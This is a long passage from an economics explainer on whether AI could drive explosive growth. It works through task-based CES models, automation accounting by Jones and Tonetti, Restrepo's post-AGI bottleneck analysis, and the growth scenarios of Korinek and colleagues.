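This is the CES function again, with a continuous range of tasks in place of two inputs. Yᵢ is the amount of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better products. Because σ is below 1, every task is essential. Either people or machines can do a task:

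Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and labour assigned to the task, and each ψ is how much one unit of machines or labour produces. The plus sign means that machines can completely replace people within a task. Replacing one task with another is much harder. A combine harvester does all the work of the people who used to thresh by hand, but extra harvesters can't make up for having nobody to sell the grain.

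If r is the cost of a machine and w is the wage, a firm uses the machine when

ψₖᵢ/r ≥ ψₗᵢ/w

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 10 boxes in that time, so each box costs $3 to pack. A machine costs $60 an hour. If it packs 15 boxes an hour, each box costs $4 and the firm keeps the worker. At 20 boxes an hour the two cost the same, and above that the machine is cheaper. The machine also becomes cheaper if it stays at 15 boxes an hour but the worker's wage rises above $40 an hour.

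Cost disease partly limits itself in this model. As wages rise with the rest of the economy, firms find it worthwhile to automate even tasks that machines do rather badly, provided machines can do them at all.

Jones and Tonetti's model keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats new technology as a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This simplification rules out the real possibility that people drop a difficult task because someone has invented a product that doesn't require it.

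### How much past growth came from automation

A firm switches to a machine when the machine can do a task for the same cost as a worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards as the machine improves, for example when a box-packing machine goes from 20 boxes an hour to 40 while a person still packs about 10. Jones and Tonetti compare this with the contribution of new firms like Apple and Google, which is tiny if we count only their first year and very large if we include every year since.

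They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (gap)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from other sources. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti find a baseline of at most −0.1 percent and a gap of at least 3.6 percentage points. Capital received an average of 35 percent of income, so the gap contributed at least 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is enough to account for all the growth.

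A baseline of zero or less would mean that people have hardly improved at their tasks, unless growth from other sources was negative. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the official data already exclude the contribution of education. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a college graduate today is not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

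These numbers depend on one assumption and one unusual measurement. They assume that the tasks firms automate at any given time have, on average, higher labour costs than the tasks that remain. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while easy things, such as walking, are often hard for machines.

No official series tracks the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to make one. The tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector, then estimated how far each task had been automated at ten-year intervals, using fractions for partly automated tasks. The automated share is the average over all tasks.

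| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by machines | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

By this estimate, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share of income rose far less than the share of tasks done by machines. In the model, this happens because each newly automated task moves spending from people to machines, but as machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending.

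These opposing forces also explain why capital appears to have become less effective, which counts in the task model's favour. If we treat capital as a single input, as in older growth models, its effectiveness in American private business fell by 1 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. In 2025, Alwyn Young had already found a similar decline using other data. Machines clearly did not get worse over that period. In the task model, capital looks less effective because the economy spreads it over more and more tasks.

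Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving at the same rate, but only on the third of tasks they already did. Annual TFP growth is 1.0 percentage point lower, a drop of 87 percent. Capital's share of income falls to almost zero, because the automated tasks become so cheap that further improvement in them hardly matters. On this account, growth depended on repeatedly moving the bottleneck by automating more tasks, not just on better machines.

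The loss is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, where a figure above 100 means that TFP would have fallen. The loss is larger when tasks substitute more easily because σ also affects the estimated gap between machines and people. With a higher σ, the model attributes more of the observed growth in labour productivity to automation and less to people improving, so the inferred gap widens to 6.2 points.

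The result depends even more on the ChatGPT estimate. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1, and the accounting no longer shows that automation contributed much. The estimate may be too high. The printed instructions ask for tasks that already existed in 1950 and warn the model not to neglect those that machines have since taken over. A list made this way leaves out work that appeared later, some of which people still do. The instructions for the car industry also tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version.

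In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change, which they did. In that draft, the gap was at least 5 points, and freezing automation would have eliminated "essentially all" TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave at Princeton in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from the March draft.

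Losses in individual industries are lower, partly because most of the calculations freeze automation in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. The freeze removes 57 percent of TFP growth in car making, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing. In farming, a freeze from 1950 removes 28 percent. All of these figures are lower bounds within the model. They also assume that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same pace even with fewer uses for them, so they are better read as accounting than as estimates of what would have happened.

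### What infinitely productive machines would add

The model also makes it simple to calculate how much richer the economy would get in the extreme case where AI makes some group of tasks infinitely productive overnight.

Let s be the group's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to those tasks. In a CES function, a group's cost share equals its part of the sum inside the brackets. With σ below 1, that part falls to zero when the output of the chosen tasks goes to infinity. The sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its old value. To get output we raise the sum to the power σ/(σ − 1), which is negative, so a smaller sum means more output:

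New output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 1 percent. Two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that AI takes over cognitive work accounting for half of that share. Infinite productivity in this third of the economy would raise output by 19 percent (they report 18).

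The formula holds the output of every other task fixed. This is a strong restriction, because the people who used to do the automated tasks are now free to do something else. If they could do the remaining tasks just as well as the people already there, and machines and other inputs could move too, each remaining task would get 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs. The total gain would then be

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

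The table compares the two cases at σ = 0.3. The last column follows from the formula above; Jones and Tonetti do not report it.

| Cost share of the infinitely productive tasks | Gain if other tasks' output stays fixed | Gain if freed inputs do the other tasks equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | about 1% | about 3% |
| One third (half of all labour) | 19% | 78% |
| One half | 35% | output × 2.7 |
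| 95% | output × 3.6 | output × 72 |
| 99% | output × 7.2 | output × 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

In the 100-worker economy, too, the size of the gain depended on whether workers could change jobs.

For cognitive work, the gain probably lies between 19 and 78 percent. A redundant accountant cannot start rewiring houses immediately, and may never do it as well as an electrician. But it is also unrealistic to assume that nursing, building and teaching would stay at their present levels in the long run while a large part of the workforce sat idle. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent gain adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, while a 78 percent gain adds about 2.9. That difference is roughly the gap between Cowen's forecast and the one by Moll and Imas, and it depends only on how well displaced people can do other work.

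Jones and Tonetti present the fixed-output formula as a warm-up exercise. In their full model, workers move between tasks, and the larger exponent, 1/(1 − σ), appears in the expression for how automation raises the effectiveness of labour. The 19 percent figure is therefore smaller than the full model would give once people had found new work, so quoting it as a ceiling on what AI can do is a mistake.

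These numbers depend heavily on σ. With the output of other tasks fixed, infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and more than triples it at σ = 0.75. Popular versions of the calculation don't always use the same value. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that infinite software would make the economy 2 percent richer, which is the result at σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist, citing Jones's journal article, reports that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2, while σ = 0.3 would give 35 percent.

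The bottom rows of the table are the most relevant to the argument about AI. Extending AI from a third of the economy to 95 percent matters far more than improving the first third, and the last few percent matter most. In the fixed-output case, moving from 95 to 99 percent doubles output again. Someone who thinks AI will soon do nearly everything can accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect enormous gains, particularly if people can move into the remaining work.

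### The evidence that σ is below 1

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy. Economists have instead spent decades estimating how easily capital in general replaces labour in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) argue for an average of 0.3. They also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025).

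These figures put an upper bound on σ if the task model is right. If robots become cheaper but the set of automated tasks stays the same, factories can use more robots on the jobs robots already do, but the tasks that still need people soon limit them, and σ describes how tight that limit is. Given more time, factories also hand some human tasks to robots. A study that observes both responses finds more substitution between capital and labour than σ alone would allow. Jones and Tonetti therefore regard 0.3 as a reasonable value for σ, even though some of the estimates are higher.

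The same reasoning implies that measured substitution in response to cheap capital should be greater in the long run than in the short run, because firms need time to redesign work and buy machines for new tasks. In the model, the economy becomes more flexible because machines take over more tasks, while σ itself stays at 0.3. For a forecast over decades, the speed at which AI takes over new tasks therefore matters as much as σ, and we can infer little from a low σ alone about where the economy ends up.

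The extreme calculations also call for caution because all the estimates of σ come from economies in which the relative cost of capital and labour changed by ordinary amounts. The infinite-productivity formula assumes that σ would stay the same if some tasks became free. If cognitive work were free, people might find ways to reorganise production around it that they have no reason to look for now, which would make σ higher. σ could also be lower if the easy substitutions come first.

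Computing offers a more direct test. With σ below 1, its share of total income should have fallen as it became cheaper, unless it took over enough new tasks. The share of American private business income going to computers and other information technology rose from around 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers have become more widespread and far more powerful. Electricity and artificial light followed the same pattern.

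The decline in computing's share of income is good evidence that computing power has not been an easy substitute for everything else. It is also hard to explain if σ is 1 or above, because computers took over many new tasks after 2000, which should have pushed their share up further. The share can rise for a few years when firms find enough new uses for computers, as it did in the late 1990s. The figures for the decline come from data published in December 2024, so they include little of the current spending on AI. If the share climbed well past 4.3 percent and stayed there, that would suggest AI is taking over tasks faster than its falling price shrinks those tasks' share of income.

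### Running the model forward

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Weak links slow this feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. They also assume that new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, which slows it further.

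The model is run with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues past automation, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere start improving as they have in computer manufacturing, where the gap is 9.5 points.

On historical patterns, income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth simply stayed at its initial rate. That is less than the economy normally grows in seven years. If the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. In that case income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a property of the equations, of course, and not something Jones and Tonetti expect anyone to see. Other limits would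 bind first.)

These figures are from the March draft, and other versions differ:

| Version, 2026 | Income per person above trend in 2040, historical patterns | The same in 2060 | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January draft | 4% | 19% | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| Jones, May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

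The May slides rename the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In this case, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent by 2030. The blog Bayesian Investor, which disputes the forecast and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, cites the same 13 percent from a later draft of the paper. That draft apparently uses a lower σ of 0.2. This change alone would slow the acceleration, so other numbers in the model must have changed too.

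The January figures have been quoted most widely. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) uses the figure of 4 percent by 2040 as an example of what economists tell AI researchers. That figure comes from a draft that had only the historical case, so anyone who quotes it alone leaves out the scenario in which AI breaks with the past. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. The range between them, from 2 to 13 percent growth in 2040, covers nearly every forecast in the debate.

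Both simulations begin in 2020, but the American economy has not grown at anything like the fast case's 4 to 6 percent a year since then. The "2040" in that case is better read as twenty years after machines in general begin to improve like computers. The model cannot show whether that has begun.

### Three endings

The outcome in the very long run depends on the hardest task in the economy. Jones and Tonetti work through three possibilities for each set of numbers.

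If machines can eventually do every task more cheaply than people, the economy becomes fully automated. Output then depends on machines alone, and machines can produce more machines, so growth explodes. All income goes to the owners of capital.

If people must always do some tasks, 3 percent of them in the simulations, growth speeds up for a long time and then slows. Machines become so productive at everything else that only the human tasks limit output, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year based on introspection. This is Baumol's result. Workers then receive nearly all the income because their work is the only scarce thing left. The economy could still be many times richer by then, as the 95 percent row in the earlier table suggests.

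In the baseline, machines keep taking over tasks but never quite finish. The human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. Whether growth explodes in this case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. They give an approximation that uses observable quantities:

Φ ≈ (ψ̂ₗ + x/(1 − σ)) / g

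Here ψ̂ₗ is the annual rate at which people improve at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. Based on historical patterns, the expression equals (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. For the computer sector, where x is 4 percent, it is about 2.

When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. A fuller calculation for the historical case gives Φ = 0.95, so with population growing at 1 percent a year, growth per person eventually reaches 19 percent a year. Even the simulation behind the most cautious forecasts therefore leads to growth that Moll and Imas would call extraordinary, but only after a very long time, because an economy with Φ near 1 accelerates extremely slowly.

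With Φ this close to the threshold, the model's predictions for the distant future are very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the approximation would put Φ at 1.3, and growth would explode on historical patterns alone. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate were twice the true rate, Φ would be about 0.57, and long-run growth would be 1.3 percent a year. With a constant population, growth eventually dies out if Φ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the next few decades is therefore much more robust than their predictions for the next few centuries.

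Weak links slow growth even when the model makes an explosion in growth certain. With Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2 percent, a simplified version of the model reaches infinite income in about 23 years, while the full simulation takes about 40. Jones cites self-driving cars as a real-world example of this kind of delay. Their development has taken more than twenty years since driverless vehicles raced in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He still expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he thinks its dangers could arrive sooner than its benefits.

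If historical patterns continue, the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we couldn't use growth data from this century to tell whether we were heading for an explosion or for permanent cost disease. The history of automation doesn't settle the question either, because it covers the 81 percent of tasks that machines already do and offers little evidence about the last few. Jones and Tonetti assume each ending in turn. To choose between them, we would need to know whether AI and robots can learn work that no earlier machine could do, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class.

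## The case that capable AI removes the bottlenecks

Many people who expect fast growth accept that σ is below 1, that every task is essential and that cost disease is real. They object that the scarce input in these models is human labour, which stops being scarce once machines can do the same work and people can build more machines. For example, a shortage of night nurses limits a hospital only until machines can do work such as calming a confused patient.

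In the 100-worker economy, at the stage where a worker can make either 100 units of the fast good or one unit of the slow good a day, output is 99 pairs a day and can never reach 100. Suppose someone then invents a robot that is exactly as good as a person at both jobs. The slow good still takes as long to make and still costs a hundred times as much as the fast one, so cost disease continues. But the ceiling on output is gone, because adding 100 robots raises it to 198 pairs a day, and adding 900 raises it to 990.

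### Steady growth with some tasks left, explosive growth with none

Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out both cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, using a forerunner of Jones and Tonetti's model. In this earlier model, σ is also below 1. People do each task until it is automated, and capital does it from then on.

In the first case, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. People are then spread over fewer tasks, so each task gets more workers. With 100 people, each task has two workers when 50 tasks remain and four when 25 remain. In the long run, output per person grows at the rate θ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year is enough to sustain 2 percent growth, even if nothing else improves. In a simulation of this case, the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent while capital's share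 of income settles at about a third.

In the second case, machines do every task. Output is then simply Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each produces. If people invest a fraction s of output, a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, and technology improves at rate g, output grows at

g + sA − δ

If the saving rate s is 20 percent, depreciation δ is 5 percent, and machines produce half their own value each year (A = 0.5), the stock of machines grows 5 percent a year. If A doubles, the rate is 15 percent, and if it doubles again, 35 percent. Growth keeps speeding up as technology improves because no fixed supply of workers limits it. If machines also do all the research, and each discovery makes the next one easier, the equations give infinite income at a finite date.

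If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires machines to do every task. If σ equals 1, growth can explode while humans still do some tasks, provided machines do enough of the others. A low σ therefore means that explosive growth requires more automation, but doesn't rule it out.

Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that would remain after full automation. Good ideas may become harder to find, for machines as well as people. Physical laws may stop some essential technologies from improving. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power plants have become only modestly more efficient and can improve little more. Still, an economy can build more power plants of the same efficiency, just as the 100-worker economy could add robots that were no better than people. The limit on efficiency would restrict output only if something else, such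 as fuel, metal or land, limited how many plants the economy could build.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result without choosing a value for σ. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that some finite amount of compute can replicate each kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of "compute" and assumes that computer systems can control whatever machines they need.

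He then divides work in two:

- **Bottleneck work** is work that an economy growing without limit must keep expanding, or else the value of one more unit of it rises without limit.
- **Supplementary work** is work that can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows without limit, and whose value per unit also stays bounded.

Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, logistics, science and national security. His definition of a bottleneck also covers tasks that don't put a ceiling on output. In a CES function, it covers every task, even when σ is above 1, because an extra unit of any task held fixed keeps rising in value as everything else grows.

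That rising value leads to automation. Say it takes 1,000 units of compute to replicate an hour of night nursing, and each unit could produce a dollar's worth of something else. Automating the hour costs $1,000, so a hospital that pays its nurses $50 an hour leaves the work to them. As compute expands, the economy produces more of everything else while nursing hours stay the same, so an extra hour of nursing becomes more valuable. Once that hour is worth more than $1,000, the compute produces more value in nursing than elsewhere. The nurse's wage can't rise above $1,000 an hour, since nobody will pay her more than it costs to replace her. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck task, so compute eventually does some of all of them.

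After that, output takes the form

Y = A(Q + H) + N

where Q is the supply of compute, A is the output from one unit of it, H is the compute that it would take to replace the people who still do automated kinds of work, and N is the output of supplementary work left to people. H and N are bounded. Only Q keeps growing, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. If compute also does scientific research, output grows faster, at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing at 10 percent a year and β equal to 2, output grows at 15 percent.

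Restrepo finds no explosion to infinite income because he assumes that compute grows at a given rate, whereas in the model by Aghion and colleagues, higher output pays for more machines. His model can therefore explain why human labour stops being a bottleneck, but he assumes the speed of growth afterwards.

The wait for enough compute could be long. Restrepo cites an estimate from early 2023 that the world's computers could perform 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If replicating a worker takes as much compute as a brain does, those computers could have replicated 1,000 to 100,000 workers. Matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute, which would take 16 to 23 years to reach if compute doubled every year. Better algorithms could shorten this a great deal, and nobody knows how much compute a typical job needs.

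People may keep supplementary work permanently, because compute is more valuable in other uses. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and live performance, so Baumol's string quartet could survive but no longer slow the economy's growth. Wages for this work stay below the cost of the compute that could replace it, and labour's share of income falls toward zero as the economy grows. Even so, if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could always produce among themselves as they did before. Widespread employment would therefore not be evidence that human labour still limits growth.

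The transition can be gradual or abrupt. If compute is scarce, people move out of each automated task slowly, and their wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms lack only a method for automating a task, they automate it as soon as someone discovers one, and wages can jump.

### Objections from Restrepo's discussants

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt both assumptions of Restrepo's paper. His production function has only labour and compute as inputs. If production also needs rare minerals, space and energy, AI has to find substitutes for them too, or they will limit output after human labour no longer does. Restrepo answers in part that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. That is plausible for energy, but he doesn't model the expansion.

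Growth in compute may also slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving quickly for longer but face the same physical limits. But Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute for language models between 2014 and 2023, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware.

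They also argue that automation can be possible for decades before it saves money. According to one study of tasks that computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This can't be true of many tasks. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so employing people would still be cheaper after two decades only for tasks where automation starts out costing roughly a million times as much.

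The discussants make Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach on one point. They argue that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because people watch sport for the human struggle. But AI only has to do a set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit, and an economy can presumably grow with a fixed number of footballers. Anyone who cites a job that AI will never do as a bottleneck therefore also has to explain why the rest of the economy cannot grow without more of that work.

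### Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu

The argument for explosive growth also draws on history from before the era of steady 2 percent growth. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. He points out that growth sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. More output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because people can turn extra output into extra AI workers.

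Davidson takes seriously the objection that a few tasks left to people could hold growth back, but he answers that it applies only if such tasks remain, and that sufficiently advanced AI might not leave any. He calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

Growth could also be extremely fast for a while before the last tasks start to limit it. On the more generous of the earlier figures for σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy multiplies output by 1.78, and infinite productivity in 95 percent of it multiplies output by 72. An economy that went from a third to 95 percent in 20 years would grow at about 20 percent a year, even though people still did the last 5 percent.

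In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments on both sides and find three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster than today's. First, an AI workforce can expand along with output, which restores Davidson's loop. Second, it can expand quickly, because copying software and building chips take less time than raising children. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would produce a large gain in the level of output over a short period.

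They weigh these against nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They think most of the objections are unlikely to be decisive. They leave open how much physical bottlenecks will matter, how strictly governments will regulate, how quickly automation will proceed and how valuable superhuman abilities will be. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

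Erdil later led the work on GATE (2025), the Epoch AI model behind the forecast of 30 percent growth by 2035. In GATE, investors buy compute, compute automates tasks, and the additional output funds more compute, which is the link missing from Restrepo's model. GATE includes bottlenecks, since it treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another, but it still produces high growth rates because it assumes that enough compute eventually automates everything.

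### Criticisms of Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti's cautious forecast assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Coey doubts this and lists several things their model leaves out.

Coey points out that research responds to incentives. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity in every task according to a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would direct their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The incentive is large, since late improvements in the 100-worker economy were worth far more in the slow good than in the fast one. But inventors have had similar incentives for as long as health care and education have been getting more expensive. The historical rate of automation that Jones and Tonetti use, 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, already includes the effect of those incentives. Coey's point would change the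 forecast if AI made research more effective on hard-to-automate tasks than it has been in the past, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, so that the output of task i becomes

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ + ψdᵢDᵢ

where D is the stock of digital labour and ψd is how good it is at each task. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, which he regards as the main drag on growth. But D enters the equation in exactly the same way as K, and machines in the original model can already replace people completely within a task. What digital workers would change is the speed, since they might take over most office work within a few years. If they couldn't do physical work, the people who do it would still limit output.

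Coey also suggests that, because people and machines often do a task together, better AI could make people more productive at the tasks machines cannot take over. This suggestion matters more in the long run. If some tasks always need a person, long-run growth in Jones and Tonetti's model equals the rate at which people become more productive, so AI tools that raised this rate from 0.5 percent a year to 3 percent would raise long-run growth to 3 percent. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that he has not built any of the extensions he suggests.

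Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that general-purpose robots would make σ irrelevant. He is right that σ would no longer put a ceiling on output. When the same kind of machine can do every task, its owners divide the machines among the tasks in the best proportions, and output is Y = BK, where K is the number of machines and B is output per machine. Doubling the number of machines doubles output whatever σ is.

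But σ still affects B, and B determines how fast the machines can multiply. Robots might start out equally good at two equally important tasks and then become a hundred times better at one. Output per robot would double if σ is 0, rise 3.3-fold if σ is 0.5, and rise tenfold if σ is 1. With the investment and wear assumed earlier, a robot economy that had been growing at 5 percent a year would then grow at about 15 percent with σ at 0 and 28 percent with σ at 0.5. σ also matters if robots need some mineral that nobody can produce faster, and throughout the years before robots can do everything.

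In slides from February 2026, Jones considers what happens if AI and robots can do every human task more cheaply, and gives a dramatic acceleration of growth as one of two scenarios. He and Tonetti can still reply that the date of full automation depends on how quickly machines take over the last tasks. They estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate, reaching 99 percent would take about 170 years. At the rate they use for the computer industry, 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, it would take about 72 years, and at 20 percent a year about 13. Someone who expects full automation within a couple of decades therefore has to believe that machines will take over the remaining tasks roughly ten times faster than they have since 1950. General-purpose AI might do that, since a single system can learn many jobs, but we cannot learn from the model whether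 it will.

### How a model with bottlenecks reaches 15 percent growth

Jones also co-developed a model that produces very fast growth by 2030 without full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, sets σ at 0.5 and compares three scenarios for the United States without assigning them probabilities. The task shares in the table are shares of what the economy pays for labour.

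| Assumption or result for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI could help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work actually uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity in those tasks | × 1.35 | × 1.57 | × 2.2 |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
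| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the modest scenario, AI does about the same share of tasks as Acemoglu assumes. In the extreme scenario, people still do all the physical work and about half of the cognitive work.

The extreme scenario's gain of 32 percent looks too large next to the formula for infinitely productive tasks, which gave 19 percent for all cognitive work at σ = 0.3. In that scenario, labour receives 60 percent of income before AI arrives, AI does 30 percent of labour's tasks, and 90 percent of that replaces the worker. The automated tasks therefore make up 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 16 percent, of all spending. Making them infinitely productive would raise output by 19 percent at σ = 0.5, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The scenario makes them only 2.2 times as productive, yet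 its gain is larger.

| Calculation for the extreme scenario, σ = 0.5 | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Automated tasks become infinitely productive, output of all other tasks fixed | 19% |
| Automated tasks become 2.2 times as productive, output of all other tasks fixed | 10% |
| Full model if displaced people found new jobs at once | about 43% |
| Full model with slow job changes, as published | 32% |

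The first two rows hold the output of all other tasks fixed. In the full model, displaced office workers move into other jobs, and the economy builds many more machines. The gain is smaller when workers change jobs slowly, with unemployment at 11.9 percent in 2030. Korinek and colleagues report only the last row; the 43 percent comes from solving the model's equations with everyone employed.

This is still a level gain, but so much of it arrives in one year that growth reaches 15 percent. The model assumes that AI spreads along an S-shaped curve. In the extreme scenario, AI does 1.4 percent of labour tasks in mid-2026, about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent a year later and 30 percent at the start of 2030. The 15 percent growth rate comes from the steepest part of the curve. It could not last unless AI later took over physical work, because cognitive occupations account for only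 62 percent of employment, and the model leaves out advances in robotics.

Faster research adds little to growth in Korinek and colleagues' model. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, partly because the model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development. Korinek and colleagues say the model cannot produce the growth explosions that Aghion and colleagues describe. Very fast growth for a few years is therefore possible in the model without full automation or self-improving AI.

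The value of σ also makes little difference over this period. With everyone employed, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the gain from about 43 percent to about 42 percent. This elasticity dominates arguments about the long run, but it has little effect when AI does under a third of labour's tasks and roughly doubles productivity in them. How much work AI can do and how much of it firms hand over matter far more for forecasts to 2030. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that AI with amazing abilities has no economic impact if nobody uses it. The extreme scenario requires use to rise within three and a half years from 10 percent to 60 percent of the work AI could affect.

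The assumption about capital is harder to believe. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since the model's capital stock is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, the extra machines, buildings and data centres would cost about two years of the country's output. Americans and foreign investors would have to pay for this between mid-2026 and 2030, on top of normal investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply this much capital, but they argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. When they make capital harder to obtain, the stock is 34 percent larger instead of 56, and the gain in GDP falls from 32 percent to 21. Even that smaller expansion would cost more than a year of American output.

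## Which tasks and inputs stay scarce

Even an economy run by robots needs metal, electricity and land, so the pace of change depends on which shortages AI or people can end, and how quickly. AI might end a shortage of people to check work by learning to check it. People can end a shortage of electricity by building power stations, and a shortage of permits by changing the law. But measuring how many patients survive five years takes at least five years, unless some earlier sign predicts it. Some customers will still want a human nurse or singer, however good the machines are.

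### Checking and coordination in software

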